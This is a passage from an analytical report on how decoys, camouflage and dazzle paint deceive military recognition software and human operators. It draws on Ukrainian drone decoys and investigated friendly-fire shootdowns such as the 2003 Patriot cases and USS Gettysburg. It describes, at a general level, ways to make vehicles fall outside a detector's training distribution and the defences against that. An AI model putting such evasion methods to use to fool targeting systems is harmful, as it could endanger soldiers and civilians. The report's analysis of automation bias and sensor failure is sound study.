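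Retraining on known deceptions has produced the clearest gains. After Zhang and colleagues retrained their radar detector on images with reflectors, its mean average precision on such images rose from 32 to 56 percent, almost the original 57. Stein and colleagues used image generators to add artificial camouflage to photographs of uncovered vehicles. Training on these images raised mean average precision by 20 points for real foliage and 14 for nets, although the detector saw no real photographs of camouflaged vehicles during training. For multi-spectral covers the gain was only about 4 points, even after they had adapted the generator with 14 examples. Detectors are harder to prepare for deceptions that few people have photographed. As with the inflatable tanks discussed earlier, this training also teaches a model little about civilian vehicles such as buses.

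Another defence is to reject unfamiliar objects. Lincoln Laboratory's 1997 classifier did this, and it rejected many tanks that carried extra fuel drums. The method misses some real targets, which seems worth accepting where civilians are present. But it gives little protection from a good dummy, which is designed to look familiar.

Using several sensors helps if one deception cannot fool them all. A patch that hides a boat from a camera does not hide it from radar, so a harbour can raise an alarm whenever radar tracks a boat that the camera has not detected. A boat disguised as a yacht passes this check because the camera does detect it. Reifschneider therefore compares the camera's label with the boat's movement, assuming that a boat labelled as a yacht should move like one.

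The test combined real recordings of harmless vessels with simulated attacks. When simulated attackers labelled as recreational boats headed straight for the harbour at 15 to 20 knots, a check on how quickly they were approaching it flagged 94 to 95 percent of them, while a check on speed alone flagged 12 percent. Together, the two checks also flagged 4.9 percent of all harmless traffic and 12.3 percent of harmless recreational traffic.

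That is a minor problem if a patrol boat goes to look at whatever is flagged, but an appalling one if a gun opens fire on it. There may not always be time to send a patrol boat. An attacker who stays slow enough to avoid both checks needs at least 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles, but one who turns towards the harbour late can cut the warning time to about a minute.

Sensors can also fail together without any deception. RAND's researchers discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two of its three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would also have been wrong. The software reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds, discarding the record of her movement each time. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping that record even when the label changes. A weapon could use such a record too, and repeated label changes might count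 as a reason not to fire.

Most of these defences depend on somebody noticing the deception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a response takes days to weeks and distributing a software update takes hours, but they say that discovering the problem may depend on luck and on how often people check the results. False alarms are easier to discover than misses because a force can examine what it hit, but that is too late to protect the passengers if the target was a bus.

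## What the war in Ukraine shows about decoys

An army can examine what it hit only if it can reach the wreckage, as NATO did after its 1999 air campaign against Serbian forces in Kosovo. The Pentagon had estimated in June that aircraft had hit 120 tanks and self-propelled guns. A NATO team then visited 429 sites, and analysts compared the pilots' reports with video, satellite images and other evidence. According to The Independent, they sorted 181 claimed strikes on these vehicles into 26 wrecks found on site, 67 hits backed by several sources, 19 duplicate reports, nine decoys, and 60 claims that nobody could confirm. The wrecks and the hits backed by several sources made up the new official total of 93. *True Blue* (2000), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Serbian commander admitted to losing only 13 tanks. It defends NATO's count, and its writer had advised the US Air Force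 on the campaign. At least 5 percent of the 181 claimed strikes hit decoys, and the share could be higher because some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes may also have hit decoys. These were human errors, since pilots picked out the vehicles by eye, often from above 10,000 feet (3,000 metres).

The war in Ukraine has produced many more reports of decoys, but apparently no public count of this kind. The best figures are for drones in the air.

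### Armed and unarmed drones on one radar screen

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities and power stations with long-range drones, mostly the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia also builds under the name Geran. *Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation from November 2024, describes a Russian plan from late 2022 to fly unarmed drones among the armed ones. A person familiar with Russian drone production told the reporters that the aim was to leave the enemy in "complete uncertainty" about which drones were dangerous.

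The two main decoys are the Gerbera, a foam drone, and the Parodiya, a wooden one. According to Maurin, both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses radar waves and reflects them back towards the radar. Foam and wood reflect little radar, but the lens gives the drone an echo close to a Shahed's.

Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force, told the Associated Press that a drone is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, a direction and an altitude. If the decoy matches the Shahed on all three, the separation between them on radar is close to zero, and no threshold helps. Looking at the drone may not help either. A soldier who shoots drones down with portable missiles said crews learn what a drone was carrying only after it falls. It might be 50 kilograms of explosives, a thermobaric warhead (which kills with heat and pressure), a camera, or rags and foam.

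The decoys deceive people relying on radar, but only partly, because the crews know that many of the drones are unarmed. They attack them all because an armed drone that gets through can wreck a block of flats, which is far worse than a wasted shot. In effect, they have chosen a very low threshold for attacking and accepted the false alarms. In the air, a false alarm mostly wastes ammunition and time, since nobody is aboard a decoy.

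### How many are decoys

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, has published monthly counts, as has Anokhin (2026) in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) reports an independent analyst's estimate for May 2026.

| Period | Drones launched | Share classed as decoys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | at least 1,889 in October | more than half | Associated Press |
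| December 2025 | 5,131 | 40% | Anokhin |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 38% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 35% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| May 2026 | about 7,000 expected | 30–40% | Militarnyi |

Decoys seem to make up a smaller share of Russia's drones than in 2024, though their number has risen because Russia launches so many more drones. Writing in October 2026, Maurin still cites media reports of 50 percent. These percentages are less exact than they look. If crews cannot identify a decoy in flight, somebody must classify it afterwards, presumably from wreckage and flight behaviour, and many drones leave little wreckage.

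By then the mix of drones was changing. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Air Force counted more than 4,000 jet-powered and 4,740 propeller-driven drones in October 2026. In November, Ukrinform's *Росія запускає до 200 ударних дронів щоночі та понад 100 вдень* (2026) ("Russia launches up to 200 strike drones a night and over 100 by day") put the jet-powered share at up to 95 percent on some days. The Gerbera and the Parodiya have propellers, so they can have made up at most 5 percent of the drones on days when the jet-powered share reached 95 percent. However, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026) lists both types in the attack on the night before 1 November, so they were still in use.

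Decoys also make the defenders' results hard to interpret. In December 2025, by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's count, Ukraine stopped 81 percent of the drones and 987 got through. Ukraine stopped only 69 percent of the armed drones if all 987 were armed, and 100 percent if all 987 were decoys. The overall rate doesn't show where in that range the true figure lies.

### Prices, and what defenders did about them

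Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000. The Associated Press's source estimated that an armed drone cost $50,000 and said the main Russian factory was making about 40 decoys and ten armed drones a day in 2024. At those prices, decoys made up four-fifths of the factory's output but less than half of its total cost.

A Western air-defence missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. A force that fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least 50 times as much as Russia did. Ukraine also diverts many drones by jamming, which uses no missiles, so this common comparison overstates what the decoys cost Ukraine.

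Ukraine has also started using much cheaper interceptors. One of them, the Sting drone, costs $2,500 by Maurin's figures. Even if a crew needs three Stings to bring down one decoy, it spends $7,500, which may be less than the decoy cost. The comparison is uncertain because Maurin gives only an upper limit for the decoy's price.

Romanenko (2026), in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*, quotes a Ukrainian commander who says interceptor drones had reached 30 percent of the total by the end of winter. That total counts only the drones Ukraine destroyed, although the headline suggests a share of all Russian drones. If Ukraine was still intercepting about 81 percent of the drones Russia launched, interceptor drones stopped roughly one in four.

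Cheap interceptors reduce the cost of shooting at a decoy, but they don't help crews recognise one. Using them may be more realistic than trying to identify decoys when the sensor can't measure any difference between a decoy and an armed drone, though a large attack can still use up the crews' time.

### When the decoy carries a bomb

Another reason to attack every drone is that some "decoys" are dangerous. Ihnat warned that Gerberas can carry explosives, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. Others carry cameras or reconnaissance equipment that can locate the radars and crews responding to them, so firing at a decoy may help the next drone find a route.

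In November 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the Gerbera-2, an enlarged version of the Gerbera with a range of 1,200 kilometres and a 25-kilogram warhead, half the usual load of a Shahed. Rushton reports that it also has a rear-facing camera for spotting interceptor drones. The agency based its description on wreckage, which is good evidence that the aircraft exists but not of how many Russia has built.

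The Gerbera-2 causes a problem that better recognition can't solve. Suppose engineers train software to identify Gerberas from video and label them "decoy, ignore". If Russia then puts warheads in some of them, the software may still recognise every Gerbera, but the instruction to ignore them is now wrong. The Gerbera-2 is larger than the original, so a careful observer might distinguish the two, at least until Russia builds unarmed ones in the larger size.

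Russia has also fitted dummy missiles to real drones. Ukrainians first saw a Shahed drone carrying an R-60, a missile for shooting down aircraft, in late 2025. Russia has since begun to install mock-ups, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says the purpose is to frighten Ukrainian pilots and attract interceptor crews, who will all want to destroy such an important target.

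The fake missile is clearly meant to fool people. Shooting down a Shahed that carries one is not necessarily a waste, because the drone may still carry explosives. The fake does harm if it leads several crews to prioritize the same drone while others get past. Beskrestnov expects this to happen but gives no figures to show that it has.

Ukraine uses the same methods against Russia. Maurin mentions the Spectr, a long-range Ukrainian decoy drone meant to exhaust Russian air defences, but reports no results. Russian crews presumably face the same choice as Ukrainian crews.

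### Dummies on the ground

A dummy on the ground has to fool a camera, and usually a person watching its video. Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* describes one of the clearest cases. A drone from Rubicon, an elite Russian unit, reached an air base near Kropyvnytskyi, about 200 kilometres behind the front, and struck what seemed to be an F-16 fighter. In the drone's video, the air intake had the wrong shape and the wings drooped. Rubicon conceded that the aircraft was fake.

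The drone was a first-person-view model, which a pilot steers by watching its video, so the dummy probably deceived a person. However, the pilot may have noticed the drooping wings in the last few seconds and carried on with no other target in reach. Either way, the dummy drew an attack that might have hit a real aircraft, which is more than most reports of decoys establish.

Ukraine also has real F-16s that can't fly, which the United States supplied for training. Two of them stood behind President Zelenskyy at a ceremony in August 2024, and observers identified them by details such as missing safety markings and the wrong antennas. Euromaidan Press suggests that such aircraft could serve as decoys. Software trained to recognise F-16s ought to correctly label one "F-16", but the attack would still be wasted because the attacker wants to destroy aircraft that can fly.

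Ukraine's dummy Patriot air-defence batteries also seem to have fooled people. According to the Modern War Institute article on them, Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots. The article treats this as proof that the decoys work. They probably do help, since Russian analysts often have only low-resolution video from cheap drones. But the totals could also be too high because officials lied, counted the same strike twice, or counted a single damaged launcher as a whole system. In NATO's review of tank strikes in Kosovo, duplicate reports were more common than confirmed decoys.

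A Ukrainian report from 2 December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, describes the opposite result. It relays a video in which Ukraine's 42nd Brigade shows a dummy of the Kozerog, a Russian mobile launcher. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, says Russian troops leave such dummies in view near well-hidden real weapons. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the source and may find the dummy first. In another case, Russian troops made a wrecked tank look like the one that had just fired, while the working tank sat in a shelter nearby.

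These deceptions target the operator's reasoning as well as the camera. The operator knows that something in the area has just fired and sees what looks like a weapon that could have done it. A second look at the same object might only confirm that it resembles a launcher. Searching the area around it would be more useful, but that takes time, and the real weapon may leave in the meantime. The operators in the brigade's video did recognise the dummy, so that deception failed, at least in the end.

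There is much less evidence about dummy soldiers. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reported in November that mannequins had appeared in trenches. In the headline, Russia is deceiving Ukrainian drones, but according to the summary, "Russian AI systems" could mistake a mannequin for a soldier. It is unclear which side's software might be fooled, and the summary describes only a possible mistake. Whether any person or machine has attacked a mannequin by mistake is unknown.

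If mannequins become common, how forces respond to them may matter more than the ammunition wasted on them. Software trained to ignore figures that never move would reject many mannequins, but it would also miss soldiers who keep still. A force that decided to attack every human shape, in case it was real, would no longer be distinguishing soldiers from civilians, and civilians in the area depend on that distinction.

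### Striped trucks

Russia's striped trucks are the most likely case of deception aimed at a machine. In early June 2026, Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* reported on photographs of Russian military vehicles painted with swirls or black-and-white stripes, like the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships. The painted vehicles appeared as Ukraine was sending more drones against Russian supply routes well behind the front.

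Experts interviewed at the time thought the paint was probably not meant for human observers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, explained that recognition models learn from colours and markings as well as shapes. Russian vehicles often share camouflage and symbols, so a model may come to rely on them. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the model was trained on.

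This explanation is plausible but inferred from the paint. Euromaidan Press cites no Russian account of the paint's purpose and no test of Ukrainian software on striped trucks. There is also no sign that anyone computed the stripes to defeat a particular model, so "camouflage" describes them better than "adversarial pattern." Arbitrary patterns on car roofs did reduce detection in the laboratory tests, so the stripes could plausibly have some effect on drones, but the size of that effect can't be inferred from those tests.

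Whether the paint protects a truck depends on whether a human or a machine sees it first. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that human operators still fly the drones remotely. A pilot watching the video is unlikely to overlook a truck painted with zebra stripes, and may find it easier to see.

The Hornet, an American-made loitering munition that Ukraine has used since spring 2026, has onboard software that can pick out possible targets, which an operator then confirms or changes. One operator may supervise several drones. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, says a human always authorises the strike. But as with the laboratory patches, an operator may never look at a truck that the software has failed to mark. The same stripes could therefore protect a truck from a Hornet but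 backfire against an ordinary piloted drone.

Russia had tried something similar before. Satellite images from 2023 showed car tyres laid across the wings of its strategic bombers, and US defence officials later cited this as a simple way to interfere with image-matching software. Russian forces have also painted the outlines of aircraft on the ground at their bases. The tyres were probably meant to fool machines, while the outlines could have been meant to fool people, machines or both.

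### Does recognition software see through deception?

The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, where Humphreys works, calls machine vision models "brittle", meaning they often depend on a few specific features and fail when those change. This seems to contradict CSIS's finding that recognition software counters decoys and camouflage. CSIS says the software can do this because it doesn't tire and it notices small differences that people miss.

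CSIS and Humphreys would probably agree that a model can learn to handle a deception it has seen often. The CSIS finding depends on continual retraining, and CSIS describes the AI on Ukrainian drones as still limited to basic recognition and tracking. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) reports that Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to have only a "brief shelf life". They differ in emphasis, since CSIS describes the model after an update and Humphreys describes it when a new paint scheme first appears.

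Neither CSIS nor Humphreys gives an error rate for decoys or camouflage. CSIS relies heavily on its interviews, and Humphreys reasons from how image classifiers generally work. One of the few error rates CSIS reports is a 1.6 percent false positive rate for Zvook, the network of microphones, but CSIS does not give separate rates for decoys and other sounds.

Based on what is publicly known, Humphreys's account of the first encounter is more convincing. It fits the laboratory results and the poor scores recognition models get on unfamiliar scenes. CSIS's claim that software can outperform the human eye may be true for a well-photographed type of inflatable tank, but it should not be extended to deceptions that are new to the software.

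### Retraining and repainting

Retraining starts when someone notices the new deception. The striped trucks were easy to notice because photographs of them were circulating on social media. A change can be much harder to notice if it affects only a few vehicles. Suppose the software normally misses 16 percent of trucks but misses half of those in new paint, and one truck in ten has been repainted. The overall miss rate rises only from 16 to about 19 percent, and a force could easily attribute the increase to the weather.

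Engineers then need images of vehicles in dazzle paint, and Humphreys estimates that retraining would take thousands of them. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies favour small models that they can retrain on small datasets, which would shorten the delay. Artificial images might shorten it further, since they improved recognition of some real camouflage in the Dutch experiments. After training, the engineers still have to test the new model and load it onto the drones, and Russia can change the paint in the meantime.

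How well the paint works depends on how quickly each side adapts. Suppose Ukraine needs four weeks to go from the first striped truck to an updated model. If Russia changes the pattern every eight weeks, the paint works about half of the time. If Russia changes it every four weeks, each update arrives just as the pattern goes out of use. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. Brave1 says only that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers adapt.

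The cycle might not go on forever. A model trained on stripes, swirls and a dozen other patterns could learn to ignore paint and rely on the shape of the truck, so the next pattern would have less effect. Or it might memorise each pattern. Which of these happens probably depends on how varied the training images are.

Retraining can also create new false alarms. If nearly every striped vehicle in the new training images is a Russian army truck, the model may learn to treat stripes as a sign of a target and give a higher score to a civilian truck with a bold striped design. Engineers could reduce this risk by including striped civilian vehicles in the training images, but they would have to anticipate the problem, and a test that counted only missed army trucks would not reveal it.

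People go through a similar cycle without any software. Haun (2019), who flew attack aircraft over Kosovo, recalls in *Attacking Fielded Forces* that the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days before the Serbs adjusted. But a pilot can hear about a new trick at a briefing and look out for it on the next flight, without needing thousands of examples. If people still watch the video, they may catch a new deception during the weeks when the software can't.

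Aerial decoys have lasted far longer than Humphreys expects any paint scheme to last. Russia has flown them since 2024, and Ukrainian crews have known about them almost from the start. Retraining a model on more examples doesn't help much if the sensor captures no difference between decoys and attack drones, as when radar records the same echo from both.

### What battlefield reports leave out

Most of these reports show that someone attempted a deception. A few, such as the one on the fake F-16, also show that the deception drew an attack. None measures how the deception changed a machine's rate of false alarms or misses.

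Maurin, whose decoy company would benefit from a stronger claim, writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result" and that not every army's targeting is automated. Maurin did observe a human reaction. In January 2025, when the Ukrainians weren't sure who was in a trench near Pokrovsk, Maurin made a radio call pretending to be in it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out of a bunker to check the trench.

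That is better evidence than most strike videos, because the deceiver knew when the deception began and watched what the enemy did next. But it is a single account from a witness with a stake in the story, and it concerns people listening to a radio. Comparable evidence about software would require a record of how the software classified decoys that came into view, including the times it correctly ignored them.

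Published videos almost never show the times when software rejected a decoy. Drone units release footage of hits, preferably on expensive equipment. If the software rejected ten dummies and attacked the eleventh, the public may see only the eleventh and think the software is worse than it is. Videos can also make the software look better than it is, if the unit mistakes a dummy for a real launcher and publishes the strike as a victory. They also rarely show whether the software or the pilot chose the target.

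The side that uses decoys has its own reasons to report selectively. It knows which dummies drew fire, but announcing a success would warn the enemy, while exaggerating one may lead the enemy to doubt real targets. The side being deceived can report only the decoys it eventually recognises. The 42nd Brigade, for example, could show the dummy launcher because its operators had identified it as a fake. Dummies that still pass for real launchers appear in the deceived side's records as launchers, possibly destroyed ones.

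Government figures need similar care. Russia has an interest in claiming to have destroyed Patriot systems, and Ukraine has an interest in reporting high interception rates and showing that Russian tricks fail. The Ukrainian drone counts are still useful because they are published regularly and different analysts can compare them. But two analysts who use the same Air Force reports do not independently confirm each other's findings.

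Checking individual strikes on the ground takes much longer. In 2010, Haun went back to Kosovo and visited six of the places attacked in 1999. Where Haun had seen the target clearly from the air, local witnesses confirmed the reports. They did not confirm the one strike in which Haun had inferred the target, at a barn with heavy vehicle tracks in the mud outside. Unexploded bombs kept Haun out of the areas where Serbian forces had placed many of their decoys, so Haun could not determine how often those decoys had worked.

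## What investigated cases of mistaken attack show

When a force shoots down one of its own aircraft, investigators can usually learn more than Haun could in Kosovo. They can question both crews, recover the flight recorder and check the weapon's settings. Inquiries into ground attacks tend to be less detailed, especially when the victims are civilians in another country. The table covers eight mistaken attacks in which machines played, or may have played, a part.

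| Attack | What it struck | Machine's part | People's part | Cause established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot battery, 22 March 2003 | British Tornado; two killed | Classified the jet as a missile | Trusted the classification and fired | Largely |
| US Patriot batteries, 2 April 2003 | US F/A-18; pilot killed | Reported a missile | Believed the report | Disputed |
| USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | US F/A-18; crew ejected | Identification system and data link kept failing | Took the jet for a missile and fired | Largely |
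| Kuwaiti air defences, March 2026 | Three US F-15Es | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| US aircraft, 4 December 2026 | US F-16; pilot ejected | Unclear | Unclear | Under investigation |
| US helicopters, Barisha, 2019 | Car; two killed | Detected a vehicle | Ordered the attack | No |
| US missile, Minab, 28 February 2026 | School; at least 168 killed | Disputed | Apparently relied on old information | No |
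| Russian drone, Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | Area near a petrol station; three killed | Failed to get round a building | Chose the petrol station | Partly |

In their published findings, investigators attribute these attacks to faults in equipment, training and planning, not to decoys. How long the attackers had to decide is well documented only for the Tornado, where they had about a minute.

### The Patriot in 2003

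Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two modes of the Patriot, an American air-defence system. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that its designers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That guidance changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for operators to control every step.

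The United States and four allies deployed up to 62 Patriot fire units for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the units' task was to stop ballistic missiles, though they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage. But they also shot down two friendly aircraft.

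The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the aircraft's equipment, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

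The Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The sky was full of friendly jets, and one coming in to land could meet those criteria. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The computer also checked whether an object replied to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer with a code. The Tornado didn't reply, most likely because the power supply to its IFF equipment had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF signal, but the missile battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a complete power failure would presumably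 have prevented the Tornado from replying to either signal.

The missing reply was a poor check on the computer's classification because the computer had already used it, among other data, to classify the jet as a missile.

The lack of an IFF reply is also weak evidence that a target is an enemy missile when friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign. At a hypothetical IFF failure rate of one sortie in 1,000, batteries could have encountered 41 friendly aircraft that did not reply, compared with nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board says the encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly" and had already done so in many training exercises.

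The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. The battery also had no second way to identify aircraft if the main one failed, which *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) argues such a system needs.

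Patriot crews' training also made them more likely to fire. They learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other air traffic had "atrophied".

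Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The British board believed that the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A second look by the same radar could therefore have helped, because the aircraft was about to fly in a way that a missile wouldn't. But the crew could not know that, and if the object had been an anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them.

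After this accident, commanders wanted a second check before every shot. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This arrangement was in place on 2 April, when a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq.

By Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference with the radar caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battalion-level officer in charge gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The missile searched with its own seeker for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

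The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched. Central Command's summary does not explain why the jet looked like a missile.

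The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire and whether the batteries were tracking the jet or nothing at all. Hawley wrote *Patriot Wars* years later and calls it "a mostly personal story", but also led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns and spoke to the investigators. CBS-11 News (2004) reported evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles, which fits either version. The Defense Science Board warns that these incidents often leave too little data to establish exactly what went wrong.

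In either version, people could have stopped the attack, but the arrangements made this difficult. If Hawley is right, one order both prepared the launchers and released the weapon. If Central Command is right, operators treated agreement between two batteries as confirmation. Both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so whatever caused an error in one could easily cause the same error in the other.

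Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, because the crews had done what they were trained to do. Central Command later said the case did not warrant disciplinary action.

In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 similarly mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

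### Why two errors were so many

The batteries made only 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Friendly aircraft were therefore the target in 18 percent of engagements, a rate that Hawley called unacceptable in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment* (2008). With so few engagements, the data are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. Measured against all 41,000 sorties, the two shootdowns come to about one in 20,000.

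Patriot had the same problem with precision as in the tank example. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to one. It estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure would probably happen eventually. The board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky in which almost everything was friendly.

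After the second shootdown, the Air Force's first remedy was to bar the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This raised the threshold discussed earlier so far that the system could hardly fire at all. Hawley says the order effectively removed the Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. There were no more missiles to shoot down, so it is unknown how many the batteries would have missed.

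The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the IFF system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control. The Army changed its training, and instructors now teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses were not much longer than before, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

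Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and so has some interest in being proved right. But the two official inquiries, which had no stake in the warning, also criticised the training that taught crews to trust the system. Hawley doesn't reject automatic mode altogether, because a barrage of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who tried to approve every shot.

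Keeping people alert enough to intervene is the harder problem. The Army general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, can test how far this applies to other operators.

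### Shootdowns since 2024

More than 20 years later, the US Navy made a similar mistake. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile reached it, and the second missile narrowly missed the other jet. The Houthis had attacked the ships with drones and missiles that night, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for more missiles. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

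The ship's IFF system had been failing repeatedly for weeks, and so had Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF system was down. Some of the crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly".

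When an IFF system is broken, a missing reply means almost nothing, but it still looks suspicious to a crew that thinks the system works. Telling the sailors on watch about the fault might have prevented the shootdown without any improvement in the equipment.

Neither Seck nor TWZ says whether software or a person first labelled the jets as missiles, so the case is weak evidence about recognition software. It is good evidence that relying on equipment without knowing whether it works is dangerous.

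As the error became apparent, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to the Navy's investigation, the officer supervising the battle for the carrier group gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late to save the first jet. But for several minutes, only the restraint of the cruiser's crew prevented a third shot.

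The investigators concluded that the captain was wrong to fire given all the information available, and that the captain's team had been unable to correct a poor understanding of the situation. The cruiser had operated with the rest of the carrier group for only seven of the previous 45 days.

The Navy's short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" for the captain and poor cohesion. It leaves out the IFF faults, which makes the failure look purely human. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting its ships' combat system since the shootdown.

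Much less is known about the two friendly-fire incidents of 2026. In March, early in the Iran war, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* says that one of the pilots was shot down again about a month later, by a surface-to-air missile over Iran. On 4 December, an American aircraft hit a U.S. Air Force F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the F-16's pilot ejected safely. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) also reports that Central Command confirmed friendly fire was the cause.

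Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026), an Associated Press report of 6 December, gives no reason for the Kuwaiti attack and says the F-16 investigation is still under way. Central Command said that Iran had launched drones and missiles towards ships and American forces before the F-16 went down. The situation around the Gettysburg was similar, but this doesn't establish that anyone mistook the F-16 for a drone or missile.

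The Pentagon now calls such events "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". That term could cover a pilot who misidentified a jet, software that did so, or a missile that switched from its intended target to another aircraft, and each would need a different remedy.

### Barisha and Somalia

The machine's role is even harder to establish in ground attacks. In 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, at Barisha in Syria. Helicopters attacked a car about 300 metres away that was carrying three farm workers home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm.

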